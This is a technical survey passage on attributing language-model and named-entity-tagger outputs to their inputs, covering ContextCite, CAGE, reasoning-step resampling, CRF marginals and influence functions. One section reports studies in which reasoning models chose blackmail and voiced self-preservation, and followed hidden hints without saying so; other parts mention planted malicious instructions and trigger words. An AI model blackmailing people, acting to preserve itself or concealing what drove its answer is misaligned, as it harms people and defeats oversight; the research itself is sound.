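A fitted formula of this kind is called a surrogate model. The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero. This penalty suits the task because a generated statement typically depends on only a few sentences. It also allows the fit to estimate more weights than there are runs. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas removing each sentence in turn (the leave-one-out method) would have taken 98 runs.

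The two methods measure slightly different things. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the log-odds of the answer fall by 4 only if both are missing. Leave-one-out gives each sentence a score of 0, while ContextCite gives each about 2, since the other sentence is missing in half of the runs. Suppose instead that the answer needs both sentences, so the log-odds fall by 4 if either is missing. Leave-one-out then gives each a 4, but ContextCite still gives each about 2. ContextCite therefore finds duplicated evidence that leave-one-out misses, but its scores don't show whether two sentences duplicate or complete each other. Removing the sentences separately and then together would show which is the case.

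The paper tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two for question answering and one for news summaries, with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. According to *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), one measure checks whether the highest-ranked sources contributed most, and the other checks whether the scores predict the relative effects of removing different sets of sources. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradient norms, semantic similarity and leave-one-out. Attention weights came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi. The comparison may somewhat favour ContextCite because the second measure uses random removals like those used to fit the method.

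ContextCite scores sources by how much they led the model to make a statement, even if they don't support it. If a model misreads a sentence, that sentence should score highly even though it contradicts the output. Wrong answers can therefore be detected by giving a model only the top-ranked sources and asking whether the statement follows from them. In the paper's tests, this worked better than giving the model the whole context. In another test, ContextCite ranked a planted malicious instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

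ContextCite scores the original wording, so a paraphrase can look like a loss of support for the claim. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes this problem for a similar surrogate fitted to a sentence's summed log-probability. If removing a sentence from the context makes the model more likely to write "deficit" than "loss", the log-probability of "loss" drops, even though the model would still make the same claim. Most readers would take this drop as a change in the claim, when only the wording has changed.

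Later work tries to reduce the number of runs or change what the method removes. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) lists several shortcuts for leave-one-out, such as reusing stored computations, scoring large blocks before their parts, and substituting a proxy model. The paper itself studies how many runs are enough to approximate every leave-one-out score at once. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares the probability of the whole response with and without the information that a single prompt token provides.

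When ContextCite explains one statement in a longer response, it keeps the earlier part of the response fixed. A prompt sentence that influenced the statement only through that earlier text therefore gets little credit. *Tokengeist* (2026) addresses this in long, multi-turn conversations by applying ContextCite again to the earlier turns that received credit. This improved every measure on all four models tested, but each application takes 64 runs over the conversation.

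### Following influence through generated text: CAGE

Leaving out the credit assigned to generated text prevents the self-attribution fallacy, but it also omits the prompt's influence on that text. To fix this, Walker and Ewetz propose Context Attribution via Graph Explanations (CAGE), which passes the credit back to the prompt.

Any attribution method can supply the starting matrix, as long as it also scores the influence of generated tokens on later ones. CAGE then replaces negative scores with zero and divides each row by its sum, so that every row adds up to 1. Call the resulting matrix $A$, with rows of zeros for the prompt tokens. The total influence is

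$$Y = A(I - A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. $A$ holds the direct influence, $A^2$ the influence through one intermediate token, $A^3$ through two, and so on. The series ends because influence runs only from earlier tokens to later ones.

Suppose a model reads the prompt tokens P1 and P2 and writes G1 and then G2, with these normalised scores:

| | P1 | P2 | G1 |
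|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| G2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Counting only direct credit, P1 and P2 contributed equally to G2, with 0.1 each. But G2 drew 0.8 from G1, which itself drew mostly on P1. Passing that 0.8 back gives

$$\text{P1}: 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.74, \qquad \text{P2}: 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.26.$$

CAGE explains a passage by adding up the rows of $Y$ for the passage's tokens. For G1 and G2 together, P1 gets 77% of the credit, compared with 75% from adding up the direct scores. Propagation makes little difference here because the passage includes G1, whose direct credit already favours P1. It matters most for a late part of a text, such as the final answer to a calculation.

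Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with row summation on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion, using sentences as the units. The scores came from five attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, its product with attention weights, and three methods that replace parts of the input. The three datasets were Facts, in which the model lists three of nine claims from the prompt; Math, which consists of word problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in; and MorehopQA, whose questions require combining information from a longer text.

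The paper's headline gains, 40% on average and 134% at most, come from one measure on Math, attribution coverage. It is the fraction of the problem's real sentences whose share of the credit is between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, but the gains varied greatly by attribution method. Averaged over the four models, coverage rose by about 90% for the method that removes sentences and 84% for ReAgent, but by only 4% to 15% for the other three methods.

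A map can also score well on coverage by spreading credit evenly. In the problem that Walker and Ewetz show, real and irrelevant sentences alternate. With three real sentences and two irrelevant ones, a map that scored all five equally would give each 0.2 of the credit. The accepted range is 0.17 to 0.5, so this useless map would get a perfect score. Propagation blends the maps of several sentences and probably makes them more even, which may account for part of the gain.

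The deletion tests are better evidence. Walker and Ewetz removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE won all 120 comparisons, with average gains of 11% on Facts and MorehopQA and 16% on Math. Some wins were tiny, but their consistency suggests that following influence through earlier text finds important sentences that row summation misses.

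#### Is influence linear and never negative?

CAGE assumes that each token passes on influence in the proportions in which it received it, but a token can receive influence for one reason and pass it on for another. In one Facts example, the model repeated prompt sentences 2, 3 and 5, and Walker and Ewetz used CAGE to explain the last two. CAGE also credited sentence 2, which they interpret as the model tracking the facts it had already listed. But the first list item could also have influenced the later ones through its layout, and CAGE would still have credited the content of sentence 2 because it has only one number for each pair of sentences.

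Ignoring negative influence can reverse a conclusion. Suppose P1 raises G1 by 2 and directly raises G2 by 1, P2 raises G2 by 1, and G1 lowers G2 by 1. If effects multiply along a path, P1 has a total effect on G2 of $1 + 2 \times (-1) = -1$. CAGE removes the negative link and gives P1 and P2 half the credit each for G2. Negative links might arise in lists, where a model that has named an item becomes less likely to name it again.

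Walker and Ewetz argue that negative scores flip signs and cancel one another as they propagate, that scores can grow without limit unless rows sum to 1, and that other attribution methods also use linear approximations. These are good reasons for keeping the calculation stable, but they don't show that the model works this way. They tested the two rules on 100 MorehopQA examples, with mixed results. With sentence removal on Qwen 3 8B, the full method had a deletion score of 0.186 (lower is better), compared with 0.212 for clipping alone and 0.214 with neither rule. With attention times Integrated Gradients, clipping alone did slightly better than the full method, scoring 0.346 against 0.351.

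Another drawback of normalisation is that CAGE can't show when the prompt hardly mattered, because the prompt's scores for any generated token always add up to 1. If a model answers from what it learned in training, ContextCite's scores can all be near zero, while CAGE still distributes the full credit across the prompt. CAGE is therefore best used alongside a check of how far the answer's probability falls when the whole context is removed.

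*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes FlashTrace, which starts from a whole output span and then, for a limited number of steps, follows the credit that falls on intermediate tokens. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) blocks a later part of the text from attending to a chosen earlier part and measures the effect.

### Explaining a passage without access to the model

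SOCRAT, the 2017 method of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, needs only the model's outputs. A separate neural network generates variations of the input sentence, usually 50 or 100, and the model under study processes each one. For each token of the original output, a logistic regression then estimates how the token's presence in the new outputs depends on which original input words were present. A Bayesian version also gives the uncertainty of each estimate. The resulting graph connects input and output tokens with links of varying strength.

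The last stage divides the graph into groups of linked input and output tokens, so that the links between groups are as weak as possible. It accounts for the uncertainty so that the grouping doesn't depend on a few badly estimated links. For a translation, each group might be a phrase and its counterpart in the other language.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested whether SOCRAT could recover known links by using a pronunciation dictionary as the model. The CMU dictionary lists about 130,000 English words with their sounds, so "vowels" becomes V AW1 AH0 L Z. The variations of a word were other dictionary words that differed from it by at most two edits. The researchers marked by hand which letters produce which sounds in 100 words and compared these links with SOCRAT's. SOCRAT's error rate was about ten percentage points higher than that of a specialised alignment program trained on the entire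 dictionary. This is a good result for a method that uses only variations of one word and isn't designed to produce alignments. But spelling is an easy case, since most sounds depend on a few neighbouring letters.

SOCRAT also detected a flaw that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had planted in an English–French translator. They trained it on data in which "However" preceded about 6,000 sentences whose French versions used the informal "tu". When it translated a new sentence beginning with "However", SOCRAT's graph strongly linked that word to "tu". Without the word, the translator switched to the formal register.

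Because the model writes a new output each time, SOCRAT's links include influence that passes through earlier output words, though the graph doesn't show the route. The drawback is that a synonym in the new output counts as a missing token. Some of the variations were also nonsense, such as "What having they: visit to his language?", and a model's response to these is weak evidence about the original sentence.

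### Resampling a reasoning step

Rewriting the output is especially useful for reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Attribution on the fixed text shows how much the existing answer depends on a step. It doesn't show whether a different step would have led the model to another answer, because the later steps stay in place.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure this directly. They cut the text off just before a sentence $S_i$, let the model continue 100 times, and record the final answers. They do the same with $S_i$ kept in place. To make sure the sentence has really changed, they count only continuations in which the new sentence $T_i$ has a different meaning, as judged by a model that compares sentences. The importance of $S_i$ is the KL divergence between the two sets of answers:

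$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid T_i \text{ replaces } S_i)\;\|\;p(\text{answer} \mid S_i)\,\big].$$

The importance score has no sign. With only two possible answers, a sentence has an importance of 0.38 whether keeping it raises the share of correct answers from 40% to 80% or lowers it from 60% to 20%. It helps to show the answer rates alongside the score so that readers can see the direction of the effect.

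In one example, a 14-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeek R1 was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four bits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. In sentence 13, the model started to convert the number to decimal, and continuations from that point reached the right answer much more often. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer, did not detect the importance of this step because the model hadn't done the conversion yet.

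The same difference appeared across 20 solutions to 10 difficult problems. Forced answers made calculations look most important, while resampling gave higher scores to sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step. A necessary calculation can still have a low resampling score if the model would have carried it out anyway. These results come from problems that this model solved 25–75% of the time, where the answers can easily change.

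Bogdan and colleagues also tried a fixed-text method that blocks all later attention to a sentence and measures the change in later predictions. Its scores for pairs of sentences correlated only weakly with those from resampling, at 0.20 on average and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, because blocking attention measures direct influence, while resampling includes everything that follows. Still, blocking attention is not a good substitute for resampling, even though it is faster.

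A model may also return to an idea after someone removes it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) counted how many times they had to resample before an idea stopped reappearing, then compared only continuations in which it never returned. They studied four reasoning models in a scenario where the models often chose blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision. Removing sentences about planning the blackmail had a larger effect. The simpler measure had shown similar importance for all kinds of sentence. However, continuations in which an idea never returns are a selected group and may differ from the others in other ways.

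Resampling also gave different results from editing the text by hand. Macar and colleagues found that inserting handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings that the models had generated at the same point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour. A small effect from a handwritten edit is therefore weak evidence that the idea doesn't matter, since a sentence the model would not have written may have little effect on it.

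The method can detect the influence of information that the reasoning never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and picked 40 cases in which it followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied progressively longer parts of the reasoning into a prompt without the hint and resampled the rest. The wrong answer usually became gradually more common as the copied part grew, so the hint seems to have slightly influenced many steps.

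The main drawback is the amount of computation. The solutions that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences, so resampling every sentence 100 times takes 14,400 continuations for an average solution. Even then, small effects are hard to detect. If about half of the answers are correct, the difference in accuracy between two groups of 100 continuations has a standard error of 7 percentage points. Discarding replacements that repeat the original meaning shrinks the groups and increases this error.

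## Explaining tags and named entities

A tagger's tags depend on one another, but because it produces no new text, an explanation doesn't have to account for a generated prefix. Readers also tend to ask about names rather than individual tags, and one name can span several words.

The tag notation affects what an explanation can show. In the begin–inside–outside scheme (BIO or IOB), B-ORG marks the first word of an organisation's name, I-ORG marks its later words, and O marks words outside any name. The IOBES scheme adds E- for the last word of a name and S- for a one-word name. With $K$ entity types, BIO has $2K+1$ tags and IOBES has $4K+1$, so four types give 9 tags in BIO and 17 in IOBES.

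BIO tags "Manchester United" as B-ORG I-ORG, and IOBES tags it as B-ORG E-ORG. If a tagger labels only "Manchester" as a place, the word's BIO tag is B-LOC, the same as if the tagger had labeled the whole name as a place. IOBES distinguishes the two cases by tagging "Manchester" as S-LOC in the first and B-LOC in the second.

### Scoring whole tag sequences

Many taggers end in a conditional random field (CRF), which scores complete tag sequences instead of choosing each tag on its own. For a sentence $x$ of $n$ words, the score of the sequence $y$ is

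$$s(y, x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} E_t(y_t) + \sum_{t=2}^{n} T(y_{t-1}, y_t).$$

$E_t(k)$ is the network's score for tag $k$ at word $t$. $T(j,k)$ is a learned score for placing tag $k$ directly after tag $j$, and it is the same in every sentence. A very low $T(\text{O}, \text{I-ORG})$ keeps the tagger from continuing a name that never began. A softmax over all possible sequences turns the scores into probabilities:

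$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{s(y,x)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{s(y',x)}.$$

The marginal probability of a tag at one word is the sum of the probabilities of all sequences with that tag there. The forward-backward algorithm finds this sum without listing the sequences. It works through the sentence once in each direction:

$$\alpha_t(k) = e^{E_t(k)} \sum_j \alpha_{t-1}(j)\, e^{T(j,k)}, \qquad \beta_t(k) = \sum_j e^{T(k,j) + E_{t+1}(j)}\, \beta_{t+1}(j),$$

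starting from $\alpha_1(k) = e^{E_1(k)}$ and $\beta_n(k) = 1$. Here $\alpha_t(k)$ adds up all the ways to begin the sentence and reach tag $k$ at word $t$, and $\beta_t(k)$ adds up all the ways to continue from there. The marginal is

$$p(y_t = k \mid x) = \frac{\alpha_t(k)\,\beta_t(k)}{Z(x)}.$$

For ten words and nine tags, the forward and backward passes each take 9 steps with 81 tag pairs per step, or 729 products. Replacing the sums in the forward pass with maxima finds the single best tag sequence, which is normally the tagger's output.

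### When the best tags don't form the best answer

Suppose a tagger considers four readings of "Manchester United":

| Reading | Tags | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both words are an organisation | B-ORG I-ORG | 0.40 |
| "Manchester" alone is a place | B-LOC O | 0.35 |
| Both words are a place | B-LOC I-LOC | 0.15 |
| No name | O O | 0.10 |

The tagger answers with the most probable reading, an organisation. The marginals for the separate words are:

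| | Manchester | United |
|---|---|---|
| B-ORG | 0.40 | – |
| I-ORG | – | 0.40 |
| B-LOC | 0.50 | – |
| I-LOC | – | 0.15 |
| O | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The top tag is now B-LOC for "Manchester" and O for "United". A heat map computed for the top tag at each word would show the evidence for a place called Manchester, even though the tagger didn't label Manchester as a place.

The organisation reading is the most likely to be entirely right, while choosing B-LOC and O gets more individual tags right on average (0.95 out of two, compared with 0.80). Both calculations are correct, but an explanation has to match the rule that produced the output.

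The result also depends on the notation, even when the four readings and their probabilities stay the same. In IOBES, the 0.50 for B-LOC splits into 0.35 for S-LOC and 0.15 for B-LOC, so the best tag for "Manchester" becomes B-ORG at 0.40. The best tag for "United" is still O. The sequence B-ORG O is invalid because it starts a multi-word organisation without finishing it.

A better target score compares the tagger's answer with its strongest rival. The normaliser $Z(x)$ cancels, so the log-ratio of the two probabilities is the difference between their raw scores:

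$$\log \frac{p(\text{B-ORG I-ORG})}{p(\text{B-LOC O})} = s(\text{B-ORG I-ORG}) - s(\text{B-LOC O}) = \log\frac{0.40}{0.35} = 0.13.$$

Suppose masking a nearby word, such as "scored", changes the two probabilities to 0.30 and 0.45. The log-probability difference then falls by 0.54 to −0.41, and the change of sign means the tagger now gives the place reading the higher probability. One map of these drops is enough for the whole name, because B-ORG and I-ORG have the same marginal here and separate maps would be identical.

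### Explaining one tag

*AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019) is a toolkit that explains each predicted tag separately. For each named entity the model finds, the toolkit treats the model's prediction as the correct label and computes the loss for that part of the output alone. Gradient maps and other methods for classifiers can then be used unchanged.

One of these methods, input reduction, repeatedly removes the word with the smallest gradient for as long as the predicted tag stays the same. The tagged word is never removed, since the method has to check its tag. In an example from Wallace and colleagues, the word "named" was enough to keep a person tag, "at" an organisation tag, and "in downtown" a location tag. These reduced inputs are easy to read and useful for finding crude rules. For example, a tagger that labels any word after "in downtown" as a location will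 make predictable mistakes.

The remaining words are enough for the prediction, but the tagger may not have relied on them in the full sentence. Wallace and colleagues class input reduction as an adversarial attack because models still make high-confidence predictions on the reduced inputs, which are usually nonsense. Input reduction also removes duplicated evidence. If "stadium" and "scored" would each be enough to identify a club, it keeps only one, and the order of removal determines which.

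For multi-word names, requiring every tag of the name to stay the same prevents the reduction from explaining a different name. If the stopping rule only requires "Manchester" to keep the tag B-ORG, the reduction may continue after the tag of "United" has changed to O. The remaining words then explain the prediction of "Manchester" as the full name, instead of "Manchester United".

### Explaining one entity

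Güngör, Güngör and Uskudarli (2020), in *EXSEQREG*, take the whole entity as the unit. They call the words it covers a region, and turn tagging into classification by asking which entity type the region has. In their IOBES notation, the score for a four-word location is the sum of the network's scores for B-LOC, I-LOC, I-LOC and E-LOC at the four words. With $\text{score}(k)$ as this sum for type $k$, the entity probability is

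$$p(k) = \frac{e^{\text{score}(k)}}{\sum_{k'} e^{\text{score}(k')}}.$$

This is simpler than the CRF's own probability. It uses only the scores within the region, without the transition scores, and considers only readings in which the region is a single entity or contains none. Güngör and colleagues omit the other readings because their tagger gave them very low probabilities. For "Manchester United", however, this would discard the strongest alternative to the organisation reading, in which only "Manchester" is a place. If the probabilities above replaced the scores, the organisation reading's probability would rise from 0.40 to 0.62.

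The tagger in their case study used morphological features, such as grammatical case, which Turkish and Finnish express with word endings. The method removes one feature at a time from all the words in the region and records how the entity probability changes. It then fits a ridge regression, a linear model that penalises large weights. The inputs are 1 for a feature that stayed, −1 for one the method removed, and 0 for one that was never there.

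The regression makes the scores harder to interpret. In a toy example from Güngör and colleagues, removing one feature raises the probability by 0.3 and removing another lowers it by 0.1, yet their scores are −0.08 and 0.08. The regression gives each feature 0.4 times the drop in probability that its removal caused, minus roughly half the average drop across the region's features. A feature with no effect therefore gets a negative score if removing the others lowered the probability on average. The order of the features within a region doesn't change, but the plain drops are easier to read and need no regression.

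Güngör and colleagues explained 22,364 regions in Turkish and 25,578 in Finnish and averaged the scores for each entity type. Many of the results make linguistic sense. Five of the seven highest-ranked features for Finnish locations were grammatical cases, including those for "in", "into" and "out of". In Turkish, the proper-noun marker ranked first for people, places and organisations. A possessive ending common in the names of places and organisations ranked second for places and fourth for organisations, but 169th out of 181 for people, whose names never take it.

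Some features ranked highly for no obvious reason. A rare Turkish feature called "Almost" came fourth for locations and sixth for organisations, although it hardly ever belongs to the correct analysis of a word. Güngör and colleagues suspect that removing it made the tagger favour a different analysis, so its score may be a side effect of the removal.

Tagging lacks standard benchmarks for faithfulness, so the researchers devised their own checks. For the five most frequent entity types, they compared the top Finnish features with another tagger's hand-written rules. All seven features that the method selected for locations appeared in the rules, but only two of six did for products and one of eight for times. Across the five types, 45% of the selected features appeared in the rules. This comparison shows whether the features are plausible to a linguist, but a neural tagger may use other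 features.

In another check, Güngör and colleagues removed one feature at a time from the entire Finnish dataset and retrained the tagger. They expected the top two location features to matter more than eight randomly chosen features from the middle of the ranking. But removing a random feature lowered the F1 score for locations by an average of 1.3 points more than removing one of the top features, and 1.1 points more than removing the other. With only two training runs per feature, chance could explain much of this. Retraining also lets the tagger learn to rely on other features instead, and Güngör and colleagues suggest that the top features had more substitutes because they occur together with many others. The experiment therefore doesn't confirm the scores, but it is only weak evidence against them.

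The method changes only features inside the name, so it can't assign importance to context such as "in downtown". Güngör and colleagues suggest extending the removals to neighbouring words. For a tagger without morphological features, one can mask words across the sentence and keep the entity as the output to explain.

### The training labels behind an entity

Sometimes a tag is wrong because of the training data, and a map over the words of the test sentence cannot show this. *Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models* (Jain, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) uses "Manchester United" as its example because of a flaw in CoNLL-2003, a standard dataset of Reuters news stories. Its annotators often labelled cities in the names of football clubs as places, and taggers learned to do the same.

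An influence function estimates how much the loss on a test example would change if a given training example were missing. Jain and colleagues apply the idea to a segment, meaning the labels on one word or a run of words. Let $y_S$ be the labels on the segment and $y_{-S}$ all the other labels in the sentence. If an annotator had left the segment blank, training would have to add up the probabilities of every way to fill it:

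$$p(y_{-S} \mid x) = \sum_{y'_S} p(y'_S, y_{-S} \mid x).$$

The product rule gives $p(y \mid x) = p(y_{-S} \mid x)\; p(y_S \mid y_{-S}, x)$. Taking negative logarithms and rearranging,

$$\underbrace{-\log p(y_S \mid y_{-S}, x)}_{\text{conditional loss}} = \underbrace{-\log p(y \mid x)}_{\text{loss with all labels}} - \underbrace{\big(-\log p(y_{-S} \mid x)\big)}_{\text{loss with the segment blank}}.$$

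Removing the segment's labels from the training data therefore subtracts the segment's conditional loss from the training loss. In a CRF, the conditional loss is easy to compute because all scores outside the segment cancel, leaving only its word scores and the transition scores inside it and at its edges. If the other tags in the sentence are fixed and the correct label for "Manchester United" is organisation, the conditional loss is $-\ln 0.40 = 0.92$.

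The exact influence of a training segment on a test segment requires retraining the tagger without those labels and measuring the new conditional loss. To avoid this, Jain and colleagues estimate it from gradients:

$$I = -\nabla \mathrm{CL}_{\text{test}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \mathrm{CL}_{\text{train}},$$

where $\mathrm{CL}$ is the conditional loss and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the whole training loss with respect to the model's parameters. A positive value means that the training labels made the test loss worse, which is a reason to inspect them.

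Even this is too slow for a large model. For their main experiments, Jain and colleagues drop $H$, use only the parameters of the final CRF layer, and treat each training word as its own segment. The part of the influence that comes from the word scores then reduces to

$$I \approx -(e_{\text{test}} \cdot e_{\text{train}})\,(F_{\text{test}} \cdot F_{\text{train}}).$$

$F$ is the network's vector for a word. The error vector $e$ is the one-hot vector for the labelled tag minus the vector of probabilities the CRF gives each tag when the neighbouring tags are fixed. A training word gets a large positive value when the network represents it similarly to the test word but its label pushed the tagger in the opposite direction.

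Computing influence for single words can hide it in longer names. If "United" has the label I-ORG, the tagging rules leave only B-ORG for "Manchester". The conditional probability is then 1, so the error vector and the influence from the word scores are both zero. Treating both words as one segment avoids this but requires more storage. For a tagger based on BERT, Jain and colleagues estimate 240 GB for all segments in CoNLL-2003 and 9 GB for single words, or about a ninth of that if the software stores $e$ and $F$ separately.

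#### Retraining, planted artifacts and annotation errors

To check the estimate, Jain and colleagues took 20 wrongly tagged words and the 20 most influential training words for each. They removed the 400 training labels one at a time, retrained the tagger each time, and found a correlation of 0.89 between the actual and predicted changes in loss. The check used a small linear tagger trained on 1,000 examples, with $H$ included, so it supports the formula but doesn't test the shortcuts for large models.

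In the next test, which used a large model, the researchers inserted an artificial marker before names in 10% of the training examples, and the tagger learned to label whatever followed the marker as a person. For every such prediction on new text, the training word with the highest segment influence was next to a marker. Ordinary influence functions, which score whole training examples, ranked an example with the marker first in only 26.3% of cases. However, searching for the training words with the most similar vectors also found the marker, without any influence calculation.

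The search for annotation errors had mixed results. On the known errors in CoNLL-2003, ranking documents by the average loss of their words worked about as well as influence. Jain and colleagues then added two kinds of error to a corrected version of the dataset. They gave random labels to the names in 100 documents, and in 20 football reports they changed cities in club names from organisations to places. Influence was slightly worse than the simple methods at finding the random errors and much better at finding the football errors. However, for the football errors it had the advantage of using ten held-out football reports to look for training labels that harmed predictions on them. Influence for whole examples found the football errors almost as well as segment influence.

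Segments made a clearer difference in a set of medical abstracts. The crowdworkers who labelled the training data had sometimes included the dose in a treatment's name, while the experts who labelled the test data never did. For test words where this caused an error, Jain and colleagues checked whether the most helpful and most harmful training examples showed the conflicting labels. Examples chosen by segment influence did so in 97.9% of cases, compared with 35.4% for those chosen by whole-example influence. Comparing word vectors exposed the conflict in 87.5% of cases, but only when the researchers explicitly searched for similar words with the same label and with different labels.

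Loss is therefore a sensible first ranking for general data cleaning, since it takes much less computation. Segment influence is more useful when someone has noticed a repeated mistake, such as clubs tagged as cities, and wants to find the labels that caused it.

### Counting errors by entity

Errors have to be counted before they can be explained, and the unit of counting matters here too. Token accuracy, the share of words tagged correctly, can be high for a useless tagger because most words aren't part of a name. In CoNLL-2003, only 16.8% of words are, according to *E-NER* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023). A tagger that labeled every word O (outside any name) would therefore be 83.2% accurate without finding any names.

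Entity-level F1 counts whole names. Under the strict rule, a name is correct only if its first word, last word and type all match. Precision $P$ is the share of predicted names that are correct, recall $R$ is the share of true names that the tagger found, and $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. Take the eight words "Washington Post reporters left before Manchester United scored", and suppose the tagger gets the newspaper right:

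| Answer for "Manchester United" | Token accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation, both words | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Organisation, "Manchester" only | 87.5% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Place, "Manchester" only | 75% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| No name | 75% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

One wrong tag halves the F1 score because it counts as both a missed name and a false one. Finding only part of the name therefore scores lower than missing it completely. Strict F1 is still the better summary when users need exact names, but it helps to report wrong boundaries and wrong types separately because explaining them requires different foils. The foil for a wrong boundary is the longer or shorter name, and the foil for a wrong type is the same words under another type.

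A system's score also depends on where the reference labels come from. In *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition*, Chaganti (2026) scored nine systems on 93 news articles, once against labels from a panel of language models and once against those labels after a person had corrected them. The correction raised the F1 scores of all three GLiNER models, which score spans without generating text, by 0.03 to 0.04. It lowered the scores of all five generative models by up to 0.03, and one GLiNER model overtook the largest generative model.

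A single F1 score doesn't show which names are difficult. *SPANNER* (Fu, Huang and Liu, 2021) divides the test names into four groups by a property, such as the number of words in the name, and computes F1 for each group. Another property is label consistency, which measures how regularly the training data gives the same name the same label. If "Liverpool" appears 20 times in training, 12 times as a city and 8 times as a club, its consistency is 0.6 as a place and 0.4 as an organisation.

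Fu and colleagues used these groups to compare taggers with span models, which list every run of words and give each a type or none. Overall scores on English CoNLL-2003 were close, at 92.0 to 92.5 for five taggers and 91.6 for the basic span model. A heat map of the differences showed that the taggers were generally better on long names and names with low consistency, while the span model was better on names of medium length and in sentences with many unknown words. This case study covered only one dataset, but it shows where explanations might be most informative. For a group with low consistency, it is natural to check the training labels first.

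Such breakdowns don't always predict failures. Chaganti compared each document's score with its length, density of names and share of unseen names, and found correlations below 0.17 in absolute value. Some errors can be explained without attribution. One older tagger in his study scored zero on product names because its tag set had no matching type.

### Displaying tags and entities

A grid of marginals like the one for "Manchester United" is a good starting display for someone debugging a tagger. It has one column per word and one row per tag, with darker cells for higher probabilities. The software should outline the cells of the tagger's actual answer, so the reader can see that the tagger's answer was B-ORG even though the cell for B-LOC is darker. The same kind of grid can show the marginal probabilities of links in a parse tree.

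A grid of each word's tag probabilities doesn't show which tags occur together. If a sentence names two clubs and each name has an even chance of being tagged as a place, the grid looks the same whether the two names always get the same tag or are tagged independently. Listing the three or four most probable tag sequences for the whole sentence beside the grid shows the difference.

Most other readers need one highlight per name, labelled with its type and its probability as a complete entity. The probability that "Manchester United" is an organisation, for example, is 0.40. Selecting the highlight could then name the strongest alternative and open an attribution map contrasting the entity with it. A span model suits this display because it scores each span as a unit. When two predicted spans overlap, Fu and colleagues keep the more probable one, so the discarded span is the obvious alternative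 to show.

Readers shouldn't take the displayed probability literally unless someone has checked it against accuracy. In Chaganti's tests, a correct GLiNER span had a higher confidence than an incorrect one 76–86% of the time. But GLiNER was overconfident in every test, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.24 to 0.47. Rescaling the scores with one fitted number reduced the gap to 0.09–0.28. *Calibrated Typed Decisions for Entity, Relation, and Event Extraction* (2026) reports that a similar correction reduced another extraction model's gap for entities from 0.33 to 0.23. Models trained on the same kind of text they label can have smaller gaps. Zhang and colleagues measured gaps of 0.03 to 0.08 for three ordinary designs on CoNLL-2003, and their own training method reduced all three. If no one has checked the probabilities, ranking the highlights from most to least doubtful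 is safer than printing percentages.

### When a language model writes the entities

A language model can also extract names by writing them out, and the format of its answer determines how easily software can highlight and explain them. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on five formats. The F1 scores below are averages over the models, for two datasets with separate names and two in which names can contain other names:

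| Format | Example | Separate names | Nested names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets in the sentence | `[Manchester United ORG] scored` | 91.9 | 82.9 |
| XML tags in the sentence | `<ORG>Manchester United</ORG> scored` | 91.7 | 82.7 |
| List with occurrence numbers | Manchester United, ORG, occurrence 1 | 91.2 | 80.1 |
| List grouped by type | ORG: Manchester United | 90.8 | 81.7 |
| List with character positions | Manchester United, ORG, 0 to 17 | 53.9 | 34.5 |

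Brackets or tags in the sentence are the best choice for highlighting, because ordinary software can calculate the character positions from them. The models were bad at counting characters, so positions they give directly are unreliable. A list grouped by type avoids counting but loses the positions. If "Washington" is a person in one sentence and a city in the next, readers can't tell from the list which is which.

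Zhan and colleagues measured accuracy, not attributions, but which scores to explain depends on the format. With brackets, the model writes the type after the name, so one can explain the choice of type by attributing the difference between the log-probabilities of "ORG" and "LOC" at that point. This is probably the most useful comparison, because Zhan and colleagues found that the models tended to choose wrong types. With XML tags, the model writes the type before the name, when the end of the name isn't yet fixed. To explain the boundary, one can compare the log-probability of `[Manchester United ORG]` with that of `[Manchester LOC] United`. If the model missed the name, there is no type to explain, and the comparison should be between the log-probabilities of "Manchester" and an opening bracket where the model wrote the plain word.

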